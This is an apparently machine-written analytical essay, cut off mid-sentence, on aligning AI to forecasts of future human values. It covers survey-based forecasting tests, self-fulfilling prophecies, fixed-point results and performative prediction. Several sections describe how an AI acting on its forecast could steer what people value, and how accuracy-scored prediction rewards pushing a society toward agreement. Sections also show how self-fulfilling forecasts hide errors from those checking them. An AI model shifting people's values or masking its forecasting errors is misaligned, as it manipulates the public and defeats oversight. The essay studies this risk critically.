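# When an AI aligned to forecasts of human values changes the values it forecasts

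## Setting an AI's goals by forecasting what people will value

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Judging whether a system is aligned requires specifying what it is there to serve, which researchers call the alignment target. The target might be the present preferences of its users, a written list of principles, the values a population will hold some decades from now, or a rule for choosing between these. Under one proposal, researchers would forecast what people will come to value and set the AI's goals by that forecast. But a powerful AI working from such a forecast also affects what people come to value, so its actions may make the forecast come true or make it fail.

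*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), a paper from the Meaning Alignment Institute, divides alignment with human values into three tasks: eliciting values from people, reconciling them into a target, and training a model on it. Current methods mostly rely on what people think now. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, developers write down principles and train the model to follow them. The institute's own method is more careful than a poll, but it also captures what today's participants value. A language model interviews participants about what they value in a particular situation, and the researchers combine the answers into a "moral graph", in which the values of people with direct experience (women who have sought advice about abortion,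 for instance) often rank highest.

Present values are a doubtful target partly because they change. In its General Social Survey, NORC at the University of Chicago asks American adults whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. By the unweighted counts on the survey's *homosex* page, 76% of those who chose one of these answers in 1990 said "always wrong" and 13% said "not wrong at all". In 2021 the shares were 27% and 62%. An AI built to serve majority American opinion in 1990 and never updated would by 2021 have been serving a view that about a quarter of the public held.

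Present values may also be mistaken. Slavery was widely accepted for millennia, and a system faithful to the values of a slaveholding society would have helped sustain it. *Position* (2026), a position paper at a machine-learning workshop, argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, so collecting preferences from a wider range of people does not solve the problem. It proposes a fixed minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for variation above it. But whoever writes that standard will draw on the values of their own time.

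*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) divides the difficulties of alignment into a normative problem (what the target should be), an epistemic problem (finding out what people want and what actions will lead to) and a dynamic problem (the target changes). If values change in patterns, forecasting would turn the dynamic problem into an epistemic one, because we could use data to estimate what people will value in thirty years. Whether forecasting also helps with the normative problem depends on whether later values are better, which repeated surveys cannot settle because they show only that opinions changed.

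### Ghenis's proposal in four steps

A value forecast is a prediction of what a population will value or approve of in the future. In 2021, the philosopher John Danaher named the study of such predictions axiological futurism. *Predicting what future people value*, a short introduction to the field, treats it mainly as a way to work out what our descendants might do with the long-term future. *ProgressGym* (2024) applies the history of moral change to AI alignment, using language models trained on centuries of text. Max Ghenis of PolicyEngine, an organisation that models how policies affect households, has since proposed aligning AI to the forecast itself.

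A chapter of his book, *Simulating Values*, sets out the proposal in four steps. Researchers first train language models on old surveys, such as the General Social Survey, Gallup polls and the World Values Survey, so that the models learn what people believed and how their beliefs correlated with demographic characteristics. They then test the models on years left out of the training data. For example, a model with data only up to 1996 has to predict how opinion changed up to 2021. If it does no better than a simple baseline, the programme has failed. If it passes, the researchers project people's values forward about a century. Finally, they use the projection as the alignment target.

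The projection is a distribution of values, because Ghenis does not expect everyone to converge. In his example, 30% of a future population puts individual liberty first, 25% collective welfare, 20% care for the environment, 15% spiritual concerns and 10% something else. An AI aligned to this distribution would favour actions that score well under several of these outlooks, take care where they conflict, and avoid anything that a sizeable group would find catastrophic. Ghenis also wants forecasts to show how uncertain the shares are by giving an interval around each probability. He leaves open how the AI should turn the distribution into a decision. A vote, an average and a rule that nobody may end up worse off would each give the AI different goals from the same forecast.

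The tests check forecasts of how people will answer surveys in a given year, whereas the projection estimates what people would value after long reflection and without material scarcity. The projection resembles coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal to align an AI with what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. No population has lived under those conditions, so no survey can check the projection. To connect survey answers to the projection, Ghenis points out that richer Americans already answer differently from poorer ones. In 2024, 67% of the highest income quarter said that same-sex relations were not wrong at all, compared with 43% of the lowest. He concedes that this correlation does not show that rising incomes change values, and education could account for much of it.

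Ghenis gives three reasons for forecasting people's values instead of asking about them: survey responses pick up momentary framing and tribal signalling, a survey taken today gives little indication of how values are changing, and real deliberation is slow and expensive. These are decent reasons to want a forecast as information but weaker reasons to obey one, and his two texts differ on how much authority a forecast should have. The chapter concludes that a forecast of considered values "might be the most responsible alignment target we can specify". In the preprint that reports the tests, *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (2026), Ghenis denies that forecast values have any normative authority. He treats the forecast as one input to democratic deliberation, alongside present preferences and philosophical argument, and would forbid anyone without a democratic mandate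 to use it to override what people now explicitly want.

The preprint has the stronger argument here. Something isn't right just because most people will approve of it in 2060, and their future approval doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on people who reject it today. Values also spread for reasons other than being wise. In the discussion under *Predicting what future people value*, its author points to work by Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom on how competition, such as a race to settle space, could select against compassionate values. A good forecast of that outcome would be a reason to prevent it. But if the caveat is accepted in full, it removes the fourth step and leaves only a forecasting service for people who set an AI's goals by other means.

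### The test on the General Social Survey

Ghenis gave existing models past survey percentages and had them predict later ones. In the broadest test, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct predicted the 2024 answers to 16 questions from a 2010 starting point. The questions covered topics including abortion, marijuana, the death penalty, trust in other people and public spending. Each percentage is the share of respondents who gave the answer Ghenis classes as liberal. The model missed by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for a naive forecast that repeats the 2010 figure.

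The model's forecasts were most accurate where opinion changed little. They were exact on school prayer and one point off on women in politics. The model underestimated rapid changes, predicting that support for abortion for any reason would rise from 44% to 46% when it rose to 60% in the survey. Ghenis counts the direction of change as correct for 15 of the 16 questions, although his table shows two misses, on the death penalty and on how many people call themselves liberal.

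There are reasons to discount this result somewhat. The model's training data ran to September 2021, so it may have included information about the 2010s surveys that the model was supposedly predicting, and only the last few years of the fourteen were certainly not covered. Ghenis admits this. He also admits that he chose questions on which opinion had changed before, which makes a baseline of no change look worse. The question on same-sex relations is in his list of questions but missing from the table of 16 results.

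Ghenis put that question to a newer model, GPT-4o, in what he regards as his cleanest test. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, and NORC collected the 2024 answers between April and December 2024 (NORC, *America's Social Mirror*, 2025), so the model cannot have seen them. He asked it to answer as a social scientist in 2021 and gave it six survey figures, beginning with 11% in 1973 and ending with 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted that 69% would say "not wrong at all" in 2024, with a 90% interval from 66% to 72%. The survey found 54.7%, so repeating the 2021 figure would have been about half as far off.

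Ghenis's texts differ on how large this reversal was. *Simulating Values* reports 72% acceptance in 2022, and therefore a fall of 17 points. The preprint reports 62% in 2021 and 61% in 2022. The survey's own counts match the preprint when "don't know" and missing answers are excluded.

| Year | Preprint | Book chapter | Survey's own counts, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 13% | 15% | 13% |
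| 2010 | 42% | 44% | 42% |
| 2021 | 62% | no figure | 62% |
| 2022 | 61% | 72% | 61% |
| 2024 | 54.7% | 55% | no figure |

So the fall was six or seven points. The models' advantage needs a similar correction. The chapter and the preprint's introduction both state that language models beat the baselines by a factor of 2.2, but the preprint's 16-question test gives 1.44. In the chapter, GPT-4o's forecasts are off by 4.8 points on average, compared with 7.2 for a straight line through past data and 10.6 for the historical mean. The factor of 2.2 comes from the comparison with the historical mean, which is a weak baseline for any opinion that has been rising for decades. Against the straight line, the factor is 1.5, close to the preprint's 1.44.

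Part of the fall may come from changes in how NORC conducted the survey. Until 2018, it interviewed people mostly face to face. The pandemic moved the 2021 survey to the web, with some telephone interviews. In 2022 NORC mixed the methods, with 46% of respondents answering on the web and 44% in person (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs*). It offered a random part of that year's sample the web first and the rest an interview first. Among people who took the first offer, 30% of the response shares differed significantly between the groups. After NORC followed up by the other method, fewer than 4% did. The General Social Survey's *What's New in 2024* warns users that changes since 2021 may reflect the new methods as well as real shifts in opinion.

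The timing makes this an unlikely main cause. Acceptance barely moved between 2021 and 2022, when the method changed a great deal, and fell between 2022 and 2024, when NORC kept the same design. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) also shows a decline, with the share of Americans who call gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable falling from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and 62% in May 2026. Most of the drop was among Republicans. Gallup's wording differs from the General Social Survey's, so the levels are not comparable, but it would be odd for both surveys to start falling at about the same time by chance.

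Ghenis says the reversal fits a backlash, in which the advance of one view mobilises its opponents, but may also be a blip in a rise of nearly fifty years. He argues that an alignment target should follow the long trend, and his projections do, with acceptance at 66% in 2030, 75% in 2050 and 80% in 2100. The second reading keeps the reversal from counting against the projections, but it also weakens the evidence for them. These models have been cleanly tested only over a span of a few years, and if failures over that span count as noise, successes count for little too. The uncertainty estimates are also rough. Before correction, the models' 80% intervals contained the true figure 59% of the time, and after correction, the interval for support for legal marijuana in 2050 runs up to 103%.

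Both models are old, and a newer one might do better. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* gives some reason for caution. It tested four more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, under different framings. Naming a country often shifted the answers substantially, but some of the shifts did not bring them closer to what people in that country say. The test covered only present opinion, for which survey data already exist.

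Public opinion can change because older people die and younger people with other views take their place, or because people of all ages change their minds at once. *Sexual morality*, an analysis of the General Social Survey up to 2024, separates the two effects statistically. For most of the questions on sexual conduct, replacement explains more of the change. For same-sex relations, the shift across all ages is also substantial, and since 2020 it has been towards disapproval. Ghenis's figures are consistent with this, with acceptance among people under 30 falling ten points between 2021 and 2024. Replacement is slow and fairly predictable, but changes of mind are harder to forecast because they depend on what people hear and live through in the meantime, and an AI system could become a large part of that.

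### When someone uses the forecast

All these tests assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. This was a safe assumption for Ghenis's experiments, because nobody who answered the 2024 survey had heard of GPT-4o's forecast of 69%, and no school or legislature had planned around it. *Simulating Values* compares this kind of forecasting to meteorology, where the assumption always holds because forecasting rain does not affect whether it rains.

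Aligning an AI to a forecast of human values means giving up the assumption that the forecast won't affect what it predicts, because the system is meant to act on it. With a weak system this might hardly matter. A powerful one may advise a large part of the population, write much of what they read and help run the institutions they live under, so its effect on opinion could be as large as the trend it was meant to predict. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that people form their preferences partly through their dealings with the system, so the system helps produce the signals it optimises. Ghenis comes closest to addressing this when he grants that value forecasts could be used for manipulation, and he replies that the same is true of all social science. But manipulation requires someone who wants to shift opinion, and a system can shift it without anyone intending that.

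A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts in three ways. One is that people may hear the forecast and react to it. Someone who learns that most of the country will soon accept a practice may accept it sooner, or may start to organise against it. Keeping the forecast secret would prevent this.

Institutions may act on a forecast of values whether or not the public sees it. A ministry revises a curriculum or a company changes its rules because of where it expects opinion to go, and people then grow up or work under the new arrangement. *Simulating Values* sketches a system of this kind, in which forecast values are used in a simulated election to select policies, and researchers then check whether the results agree with the projected values. If governments adopted those policies, agreement would be poor evidence that the forecast had been right, because the forecast would have influenced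 the conditions in which people formed their views.

The AI itself may act on the forecast in ways that influence people's values. It might treat the predicted values as settled when it gives advice, or favour projects that suit them. Keeping the forecast secret from everyone would not prevent this, because an AI aligned to a forecast is designed to act on it.

An AI's forecast is harder to judge for accuracy once the AI acts on it. Suppose that 35% of people approve of some practice today, and that 40% would approve at a later date if the AI had no influence on them. For a forecaster who keeps the prediction private and doesn't act on it, 40% is the right answer, and a test like Ghenis's would reward it. If the AI instead predicts 40% and acts on that prediction, approval at the later date may be 40%, higher, or lower, depending on how people respond to what the AI does. A survey taken on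 that date would not be enough to determine how much of the change from 35% the AI caused.

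## Forecasts of values that make themselves true or false

Sociologists and economists argued about predictions that change their own outcomes long before anyone suggested aligning an AI to one. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) told a story about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, enough depositors believe it to queue for their savings, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that makes it fail. If we drop his condition that the prediction starts out false, a self-fulfilling forecast is one that moves the outcome towards what it predicts, and a self-defeating forecast is one that moves it away.

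The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already reached a bleaker conclusion in 1928. As Perdomo recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), he held that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. Correcting for the reaction doesn't seem to solve the problem, since people then react to the corrected forecast. Morgenstern used the example of Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work that out too, which makes Dover safe again, and the reasoning never ends. If forecasts of values behave like this, no forecast could be both public and correct, and an AI aligned to one would be pursuing a goal that its own actions make impossible.

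### When a public forecast can be correct

Two papers answered Morgenstern's doubt in 1954. Herbert Simon considered election polls that influence how people vote, while Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered price forecasts that influence the market. Both relied on the same mathematics, which Palacio-Vera (2023) restates in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Let f be the forecast share of people who will approve of some practice, and let v be the share who do approve once the forecast has had its effect. The response function R gives the outcome for each forecast, so v = R(f). A forecast is correct if R(f) = f, in which case f is called a fixed point of R. If R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and the outcome stays within a bounded range, at least one fixed point exists.

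For a single percentage, the proof uses only the gap between outcome and forecast, v − f. At a forecast of 0%, the gap cannot be negative, because approval cannot fall below 0%. At a forecast of 100%, it cannot be positive. As the forecast rises smoothly from 0% to 100%, the gap starts at zero or above, ends at zero or below, and never jumps, so it must equal zero somewhere along the way. The forecast there matches the outcome, so Morgenstern's chain of corrections can stop.

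Ghenis's projection contains five shares instead of one. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used, also covers this case. Any continuous rule that turns each possible division of the population into a possible division leaves at least one division unchanged.

The number of forecasts that would come true if published depends on how people respond to them. In the earlier example, approval would rise from 35% to 40% without the AI's influence. Suppose first that people respond mildly, so that approval is v = 0.3 + 0.4f, where f is the published forecast. Each extra point in the forecast then adds 0.4 of a point to approval. Publishing a forecast of 40%, which would have been correct if kept private, leads to 46% approval. The only forecast that comes true is 50%, since 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

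People might instead follow the majority. Suppose each person pictures three others, chosen at random from the population the forecast describes, and adopts the view that at least two of them hold. The share who approve is then v = 3f² − 2f³, and forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% all come true. Or people might dislike being in the majority, so that 60% approve if the forecast is 50% or lower and 40% approve if it is higher. Every forecast is then wrong, and the best one misses by ten points. The theorem doesn't apply here because the outcome jumps at 50%.

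| Forecast | Outcome with a mild response | Outcome if people follow the majority | Outcome if people react against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| 25% | 40% | 15.6% | 60% |
| 40% | 46% | 35.2% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 54% | 64.8% | 40% |
| 100% | 70% | 100% | 40% |

A correct forecast can be possible even when some people are contrary. Palacio-Vera models a population of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. The hermits differ in how many others it takes to put them off, so their behaviour changes gradually as expectations rise. Palacio-Vera finds that with a fair number of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. The problem in the table's last column arises because everyone switches at the same figure.

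Research on elections has not settled which pattern fits real opinion. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe a "bandwagon effect", in which voters move to the party that leads the polls, and an "underdog effect", in which they move to a party that trails. They attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness, and they note that published findings on the strength of both effects conflict. A value forecast could provoke both reactions at once, in proportions that vary by moral question. If an AI acts on the forecast, R also has to include the effects of the AI's advice and of what institutions do with it, which studies of polls don't measure.

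The theorem proves only that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera objects that to find it, forecasters would have to know R, including how far people will believe them. Suppose that only half the population heeds the forecast and responds mildly, while the other half ends up at 40% approval regardless. The response function becomes v = 0.35 + 0.2f, and the correct forecast falls from 50% to 43.75%. Forecasters who wrongly assumed that everyone would heed them would publish 50%, but actual approval would be 45%. Palacio-Vera adds that if all or nearly all the population are trackers, forecasters who knew exactly how far people believed them could publish a false forecast while privately predicting the true result.

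In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John D. Barrow argued that Simon could not use Brouwer's theorem because it does not apply to discrete things like choices. Each person either approves or doesn't, so the share who approve moves in steps, but in a population of fifty million the steps are too small for any survey to detect. Jumps become a real obstacle when many people, or one powerful institution, switch at the same forecast figure. A parliament that changes the law as soon as forecasters expect majority support would create such a jump. Perdomo gives an example from schools, where counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold.

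Jordan (1980) found another limit in *On the predictability of economic events*, using a model of an economy under uncertainty. Unless a public forecast draws on a very narrow class of data, there may be no statistically correct one, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. So Morgenstern was wrong to think that reactions must always defeat a public forecast, but the 1954 result does not guarantee that a correct one will exist.

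### Accuracy cannot choose the target

Suppose developers score an AI only on whether its forecasts of public approval for a practice come true, and then align it to those forecasts. If people follow whichever majority the AI forecasts, a forecast of 0%, 50% or 100% approval would come true and earn a perfect score. Depending on its forecast, the AI could end up serving a society in which everyone accepts the practice or one in which nobody does, and later surveys would confirm the forecast either way.

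Better data would not remove this ambiguity. Even researchers who knew the response function perfectly would have to choose among the three forecasts that come true. They could choose the one closest to present opinion, which is 50% in this example, or the one that leaves most people content. Either rule might be sensible, but they would have to defend it on moral or political grounds, because all three forecasts are equally accurate.

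Even when only one forecast would come true, aligning the AI to it still needs a justification. With the mild response, the accurate forecast is 50%, ten points higher than approval would have reached without the AI, and nobody has argued that this increase is an improvement. The accurate forecast also falls to 43.75% if half the population ignores the AI. The alignment target would therefore depend on how readily people believe the AI, which has no bearing on whether the practice is acceptable.

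Accuracy can even conflict with leaving people's values unchanged. In the same example, approval stays at the undisturbed 40% only if the AI forecasts 25%. That forecast is wrong by fifteen points, so an AI that aimed only for accuracy would never issue it.

### Perdomo's result on accurate prediction

The 1954 theorem assumes a continuous response and offers no practical way to find the right forecast. Perdomo, a computer scientist, removes both limitations by changing what counts as a forecast. His forecaster may choose at random between several figures. It makes predictions about individuals from facts such as their age or medical history, and each prediction may influence that person's outcome in any way, including sudden jumps, as long as the outcomes stay within a bounded range.

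"Accurate" has a particular meaning in this result. The forecaster's errors must average out to nearly zero, both overall and under every test on a list that the researchers choose in advance. Perdomo calls this performative multicalibration. If x stands for what the forecaster knows about a person, f for the forecast, and y for the outcome (1 if the person approves, 0 if not), the condition for every test c on the list is

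|E[c(x, f)(y − f)]| ≤ ε,

where ε is the permitted error and E is the average over people, with the outcomes that the forecasts themselves helped to produce. If c equals 1 for everyone, forecasts and outcomes need only have the same overall average, which is the standard that Simon and Grunberg and Modigliani used. If c equals 1 only for women over sixty with a forecast of 30%, then close to 30% of those women must turn out to approve. A longer list of tests makes the standard stricter.

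To meet this standard, Perdomo borrows methods designed for a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A society that reacts to forecasts can't make them less accurate than such an opponent could. He runs one of these methods for n rounds, observing the result each time, and keeps every forecasting rule it produces. For each new person, the final forecaster picks one of those rules at random and uses it. With suitable methods, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary machine learning, where forecasts don't affect outcomes. The computing time also stays manageable, and in that sense accurate prediction is always "efficiently" achievable.

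Choosing forecasts at random can make them accurate on average even when people react against the majority. A forecaster could toss a coin to choose between forecasting 50% and 50.1%. Approval would be 60% half the time and 40% the other half, so the average outcome would be 50%, almost exactly the average forecast. Yet each forecast would miss by about ten points. Anyone who checked the 50% forecasts separately from the 50.1% forecasts would see this, but Perdomo's guarantee for such cases covers only tests that change continuously with the forecast, and those tests barely distinguish the two figures.

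Perdomo uses a similar construction to show how weak his standard can be. The forecaster has no information about individuals. The chance that a person's outcome is 1 is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no fixed forecast is correct. A forecaster that chooses with equal probability between 50% and a very slightly higher figure passes every continuous test to within a tiny error, but its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. Always forecasting 0% or always forecasting 100% would cut the error to 0.01, because nearly everyone would then have the same outcome.

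Perdomo takes this as an argument for steering. He points out that people predict disease in order to prevent it, so a good predictor should use its influence. But patients and doctors already agree that heart disease is bad. With values, people disagree about which outcome is good. Squared error is equally low whether almost everyone in a society approves or almost nobody does, and it is high only if the society remains divided. An AI trained to predict individuals' values this way would score better if it made people agree, whatever they agreed on.

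The guarantee also depends on repetition. A hospital or a school system can collect thousands of outcomes within a few years and adjust its forecasts. A forecast of what a society will value in 2100 has only one outcome, and it comes too late to correct the forecast. Choosing between two targets by coin toss would be right on average over many such societies, but people in this one would get whichever target came up.

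### True forecasts that are still at fault

Perdomo remarks that someone who looked only at the data from a well-calibrated forecaster might think it was very accurate and had no influence. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, build an argument on that mistake. They define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that someone finds credible enough to use and that comes true because of how they use it. Such a prediction is "transformative" if the outcome would not have happened otherwise, and "operative" if it brought about an outcome that would have happened anyway by another route. For example, a forecast of 50% that raises approval from 40% to 50% is transformative. If approval would have reached 50% anyway, but the AI's advice was what persuaded people, the forecast is operative.

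Critics of self-fulfilling predictions usually object to the outcome, for example when a low credit score pushes someone into financial distress. King and Mertens argue that the self-fulfilment is itself a problem, because it hides any mistakes that went into the prediction. They imagine police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high, and who don't know that a software bug has made the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places, where the officers record more crime, and at the end of the month the predictions look good. Another changes which officers patrol those places but doesn't add any. Her crime figures don't match the predictions, so she starts looking for the fault. A captain who sent officers away from the predicted places would also find a mismatch and have reason to investigate. The first captain, whose extra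 patrols fulfilled the predictions, doesn't discover the fault and is likely to trust the software more next month. If the data scientists then add her crime figures to the model's data, the error spreads to future predictions. Merton called the same process a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite events as proof of having been right all along.

Value forecasts can hide errors in this way. GPT-4o's failed forecast for 2024 was easy to recognise because nobody had acted on it. Suppose instead that a population has the mild response, and that approval would have reached 40% without a forecast. One forecaster says 40%, and the outcome is 46%. Another says 60%, which is 20 points too high by the undisturbed figure, and the outcome is 54%. Both miss the outcome by six points, so they would look equally good when checked against a survey. A third forecaster who said 50% would look perfect,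 despite being ten points off where opinion was heading.

A forecast can also distort how values are measured. King and Mertens distinguish predictions that change the thing itself from those that change only how someone measures it, as when a teacher who expects a pupil to do well marks the pupil's essay generously. People who have heard that most of the country will soon approve of something may tell an interviewer that they approve without having changed their minds. An AI that relies on a forecast when interpreting people's answers might read ambiguous ones as approval. Anonymous surveys run independently of the AI could catch some of these errors.

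Extra patrols raise the recorded crime rate even if the amount of crime stays the same, so the record misleads. But if an AI's influence leads people to sincerely approve of a practice, a survey that reports their approval is correct. Their new view might be better than the old one, since people often change their minds for good reasons after hearing an argument. King and Mertens's argument still shows that the forecast's success is poor evidence that people would have reached those values on their own, or that the forecaster deserves to be trusted with the next target. But it does not show that values are mistaken because a forecast helped to produce them.

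Being open about a forecast's influence may not make the forecast possible to check. King and Mertens consider doctors who predict that a patient in a coma will do badly and therefore withdraw life support. Everyone involved understands that acting on the prediction will make it true, but once the patient dies, nobody can find out whether the patient would have done badly on life support. A society that openly adopted an AI's value forecast could also know that it was shaping its own future and still be unable to check the forecast. Controlled trials would help if they included a group for whom nobody used the prediction, but a powerful AI might leave no such group.

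King and Mertens also argue that when everyone accepts a prediction only because acting on it will make it true, it stops being a prediction and becomes a means of shaping what happens. This seems too strong if only one forecast can come true, because the forecaster still has to discover which one. But it is a good description of the case where people follow the majority. A forecaster who announces 100% in that case, knowing that 0% would also have come true, is deciding what people will value and should have to justify that decision.

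## Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts in machine learning

When data changes, machine-learning developers usually retrain their model on newer data. If the model affects the people it makes predictions about, each new batch of data partly reflects the previous model. Developers of an AI aligned to a value forecast would probably also retrain, updating the forecast after each new survey. What people ended up valuing would then depend partly on the forecast these updates led to.

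Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this loop a mathematical framework. A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it predicts, through being published or acted on. Standard theory assumes that the data come from one fixed source, whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a distribution map, written D, which gives the data that would result from using each possible model. Let θ stand for a model and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, meaning its error on a single data point z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it helps to produce:

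PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

In the running example, the model is a single number f, the forecast share of people who will approve of some practice. A data point is one person's answer y, which is 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. D(f) is a population in which a share R(f) approves, where R is the response function. If the developers use squared error, the loss on each person is (y − f)².

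The framework has two standards for a good model. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if its performative risk is the lowest that any model could reach:

θ_PO minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with z drawn from D(θ).

The formulas differ only in their last symbol. In the first, developers compare all models on the same population, while in the second, they compare each model on the population it would create.

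Developers can check whether a model is stable by fitting a new one to current data and seeing whether the new one does any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, liken a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces are always consistent with it. It is much harder to check whether a model is optimal, since data gathered under one model don't show how people would have responded to another.

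### When retraining settles

With squared error, the best single forecast for a population is the share who approve. Developers who retrain therefore set each new forecast equal to the last outcome, and a stable forecast is a fixed point of R. Whether retraining converges to that point depends on how strongly people respond to the forecast. In the table, each population starts with a forecast of 40%, and developers retrain five times.

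| Round | Mild response, v = 0.3 + 0.4f | Contrary response, v = 1.1 − 1.2f | Following the majority, v = 3f² − 2f³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 46% | 62% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 49.4% | 67.3% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 29.3% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 74.9% | 2.8% |

Under the mild response, the forecasts settle at 50%. Under the contrary response, a forecast of 50% would also come true, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it in ever wider swings. Since approval can't go below 0% or above 100%, the forecasts end up alternating between those two figures, and each is as wrong as it could be. If people follow the majority, the forecasts do settle, but where they settle depends on where they start. Starting at 40% leads to a society where nobody approves, and starting at 60% leads to one where everybody does.

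The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues tells the first case from the other two. It uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε measures how much the data change when the model changes. Formally, the earth mover's distance between D(θ) and D(θ′), which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, may be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The strong convexity γ is the least rate at which the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so a high γ pins down the best model firmly. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it, with the distance after k rounds bounded by

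‖θ_k − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k · ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖.

For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem applies only if the sensitivity, ε, is below 1. Under the mild response, each extra point in the forecast adds 0.4 of a point to approval, so ε is 0.4 and the gap to 50% shrinks from 10 points to 4 and then to 1.6. The sensitivity is 1.2 under the contrary response and reaches 1.5 when people follow the majority, so the theorem does not apply to either.

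Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing, even when people barely respond to the model. In one of their examples, the loss is a straight line with no curvature, so the best fit is always at one end of the permitted range. Even a tiny reaction from the population makes the opposite end fit better at the next retraining, and the model jumps back and forth forever.

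The simplest of several ways to reduce the swings is to retrain on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest batch. In the contrary population, each new forecast would then be the average of all past outcomes, and the sequence would run 40%, 62%, 48.8%, 49.7%, 49.9%. This is a "no-regret" algorithm, one whose average loss over time gets as close as you like to that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that every such algorithm leads to stability, however people respond. But the stable result is a random choice among all the models the algorithm has used, which, like Perdomo's randomised forecasts, is little help to a society that gets only one draw. When influence is strong, a single stable model may not exist, and where one does, Anagnostides and colleagues have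 shown that finding it can be as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient method.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses a penalty on large predictions, known as regularisation. He assumes that the outcome has one part that doesn't depend on the model, the "stable signal", and another that is proportional to the prediction, as in the first two columns of the table. If the developers add 0.5 × f² to the loss, each new forecast is the last outcome divided by 1.5. In the contrary population, the swings then die out, but the forecasts settle at 40.7%, about 20 points below the actual approval of 61.1%. Hardt shows how to correct this error if the strength of the feedback is known.

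He also shows that three successive forecasts are enough to calculate that strength, even while the forecasts are diverging. In the contrary population, the first three forecasts are 40%, 62% and 35.6%. The changes between them are +22 and −26.4 points, and dividing the second change by the first gives −1.2, the coefficient in the response. Simple algebra then gives the constant term, 1.1, and the stable forecast, 50%, without further rounds of forecasting.

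This would be a very useful way to measure how far an AI was moving opinion, but it works only if nothing else changes. Suppose that in the mild population approval rises by two points between the first and second rounds for reasons unrelated to the AI. The forecasts are now 40%, 46% and 50.4%, and the ratio of the changes is 0.73 instead of 0.4. The developers would think the AI almost twice as influential as it is and would jump to a forecast of 62.5%, when the correct one is 53.3%. Hardt acknowledges that the method breaks down when the effects vary over time, unless something restricts how they vary. The effects on values always vary, since opinion was changing long before anyone built an AI.

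Reading the stable signal as what people really value would also be a mistake. Under the mild response, the stable signal is 30%, which is the approval that would follow a forecast of 0%. With no forecast, approval is 40%.

### The forecast with the lowest error

Suppose people respond more strongly, so that v = 0.1 + 0.8f. The sensitivity, 0.8, is still below 1, so retraining again converges to a stable forecast of 50%. The table shows the squared error, averaged over individual people, for this and other forecasts.

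| Forecast | Approval that results | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The stable forecast has the highest error of all. Forecasting 100% misses the true share by ten points, yet it has less than half the error, because it is exactly right about the 90% of people who now approve. Forecasting 0% does equally well by making nearly everyone disapprove. The reason is that the average error has two parts:

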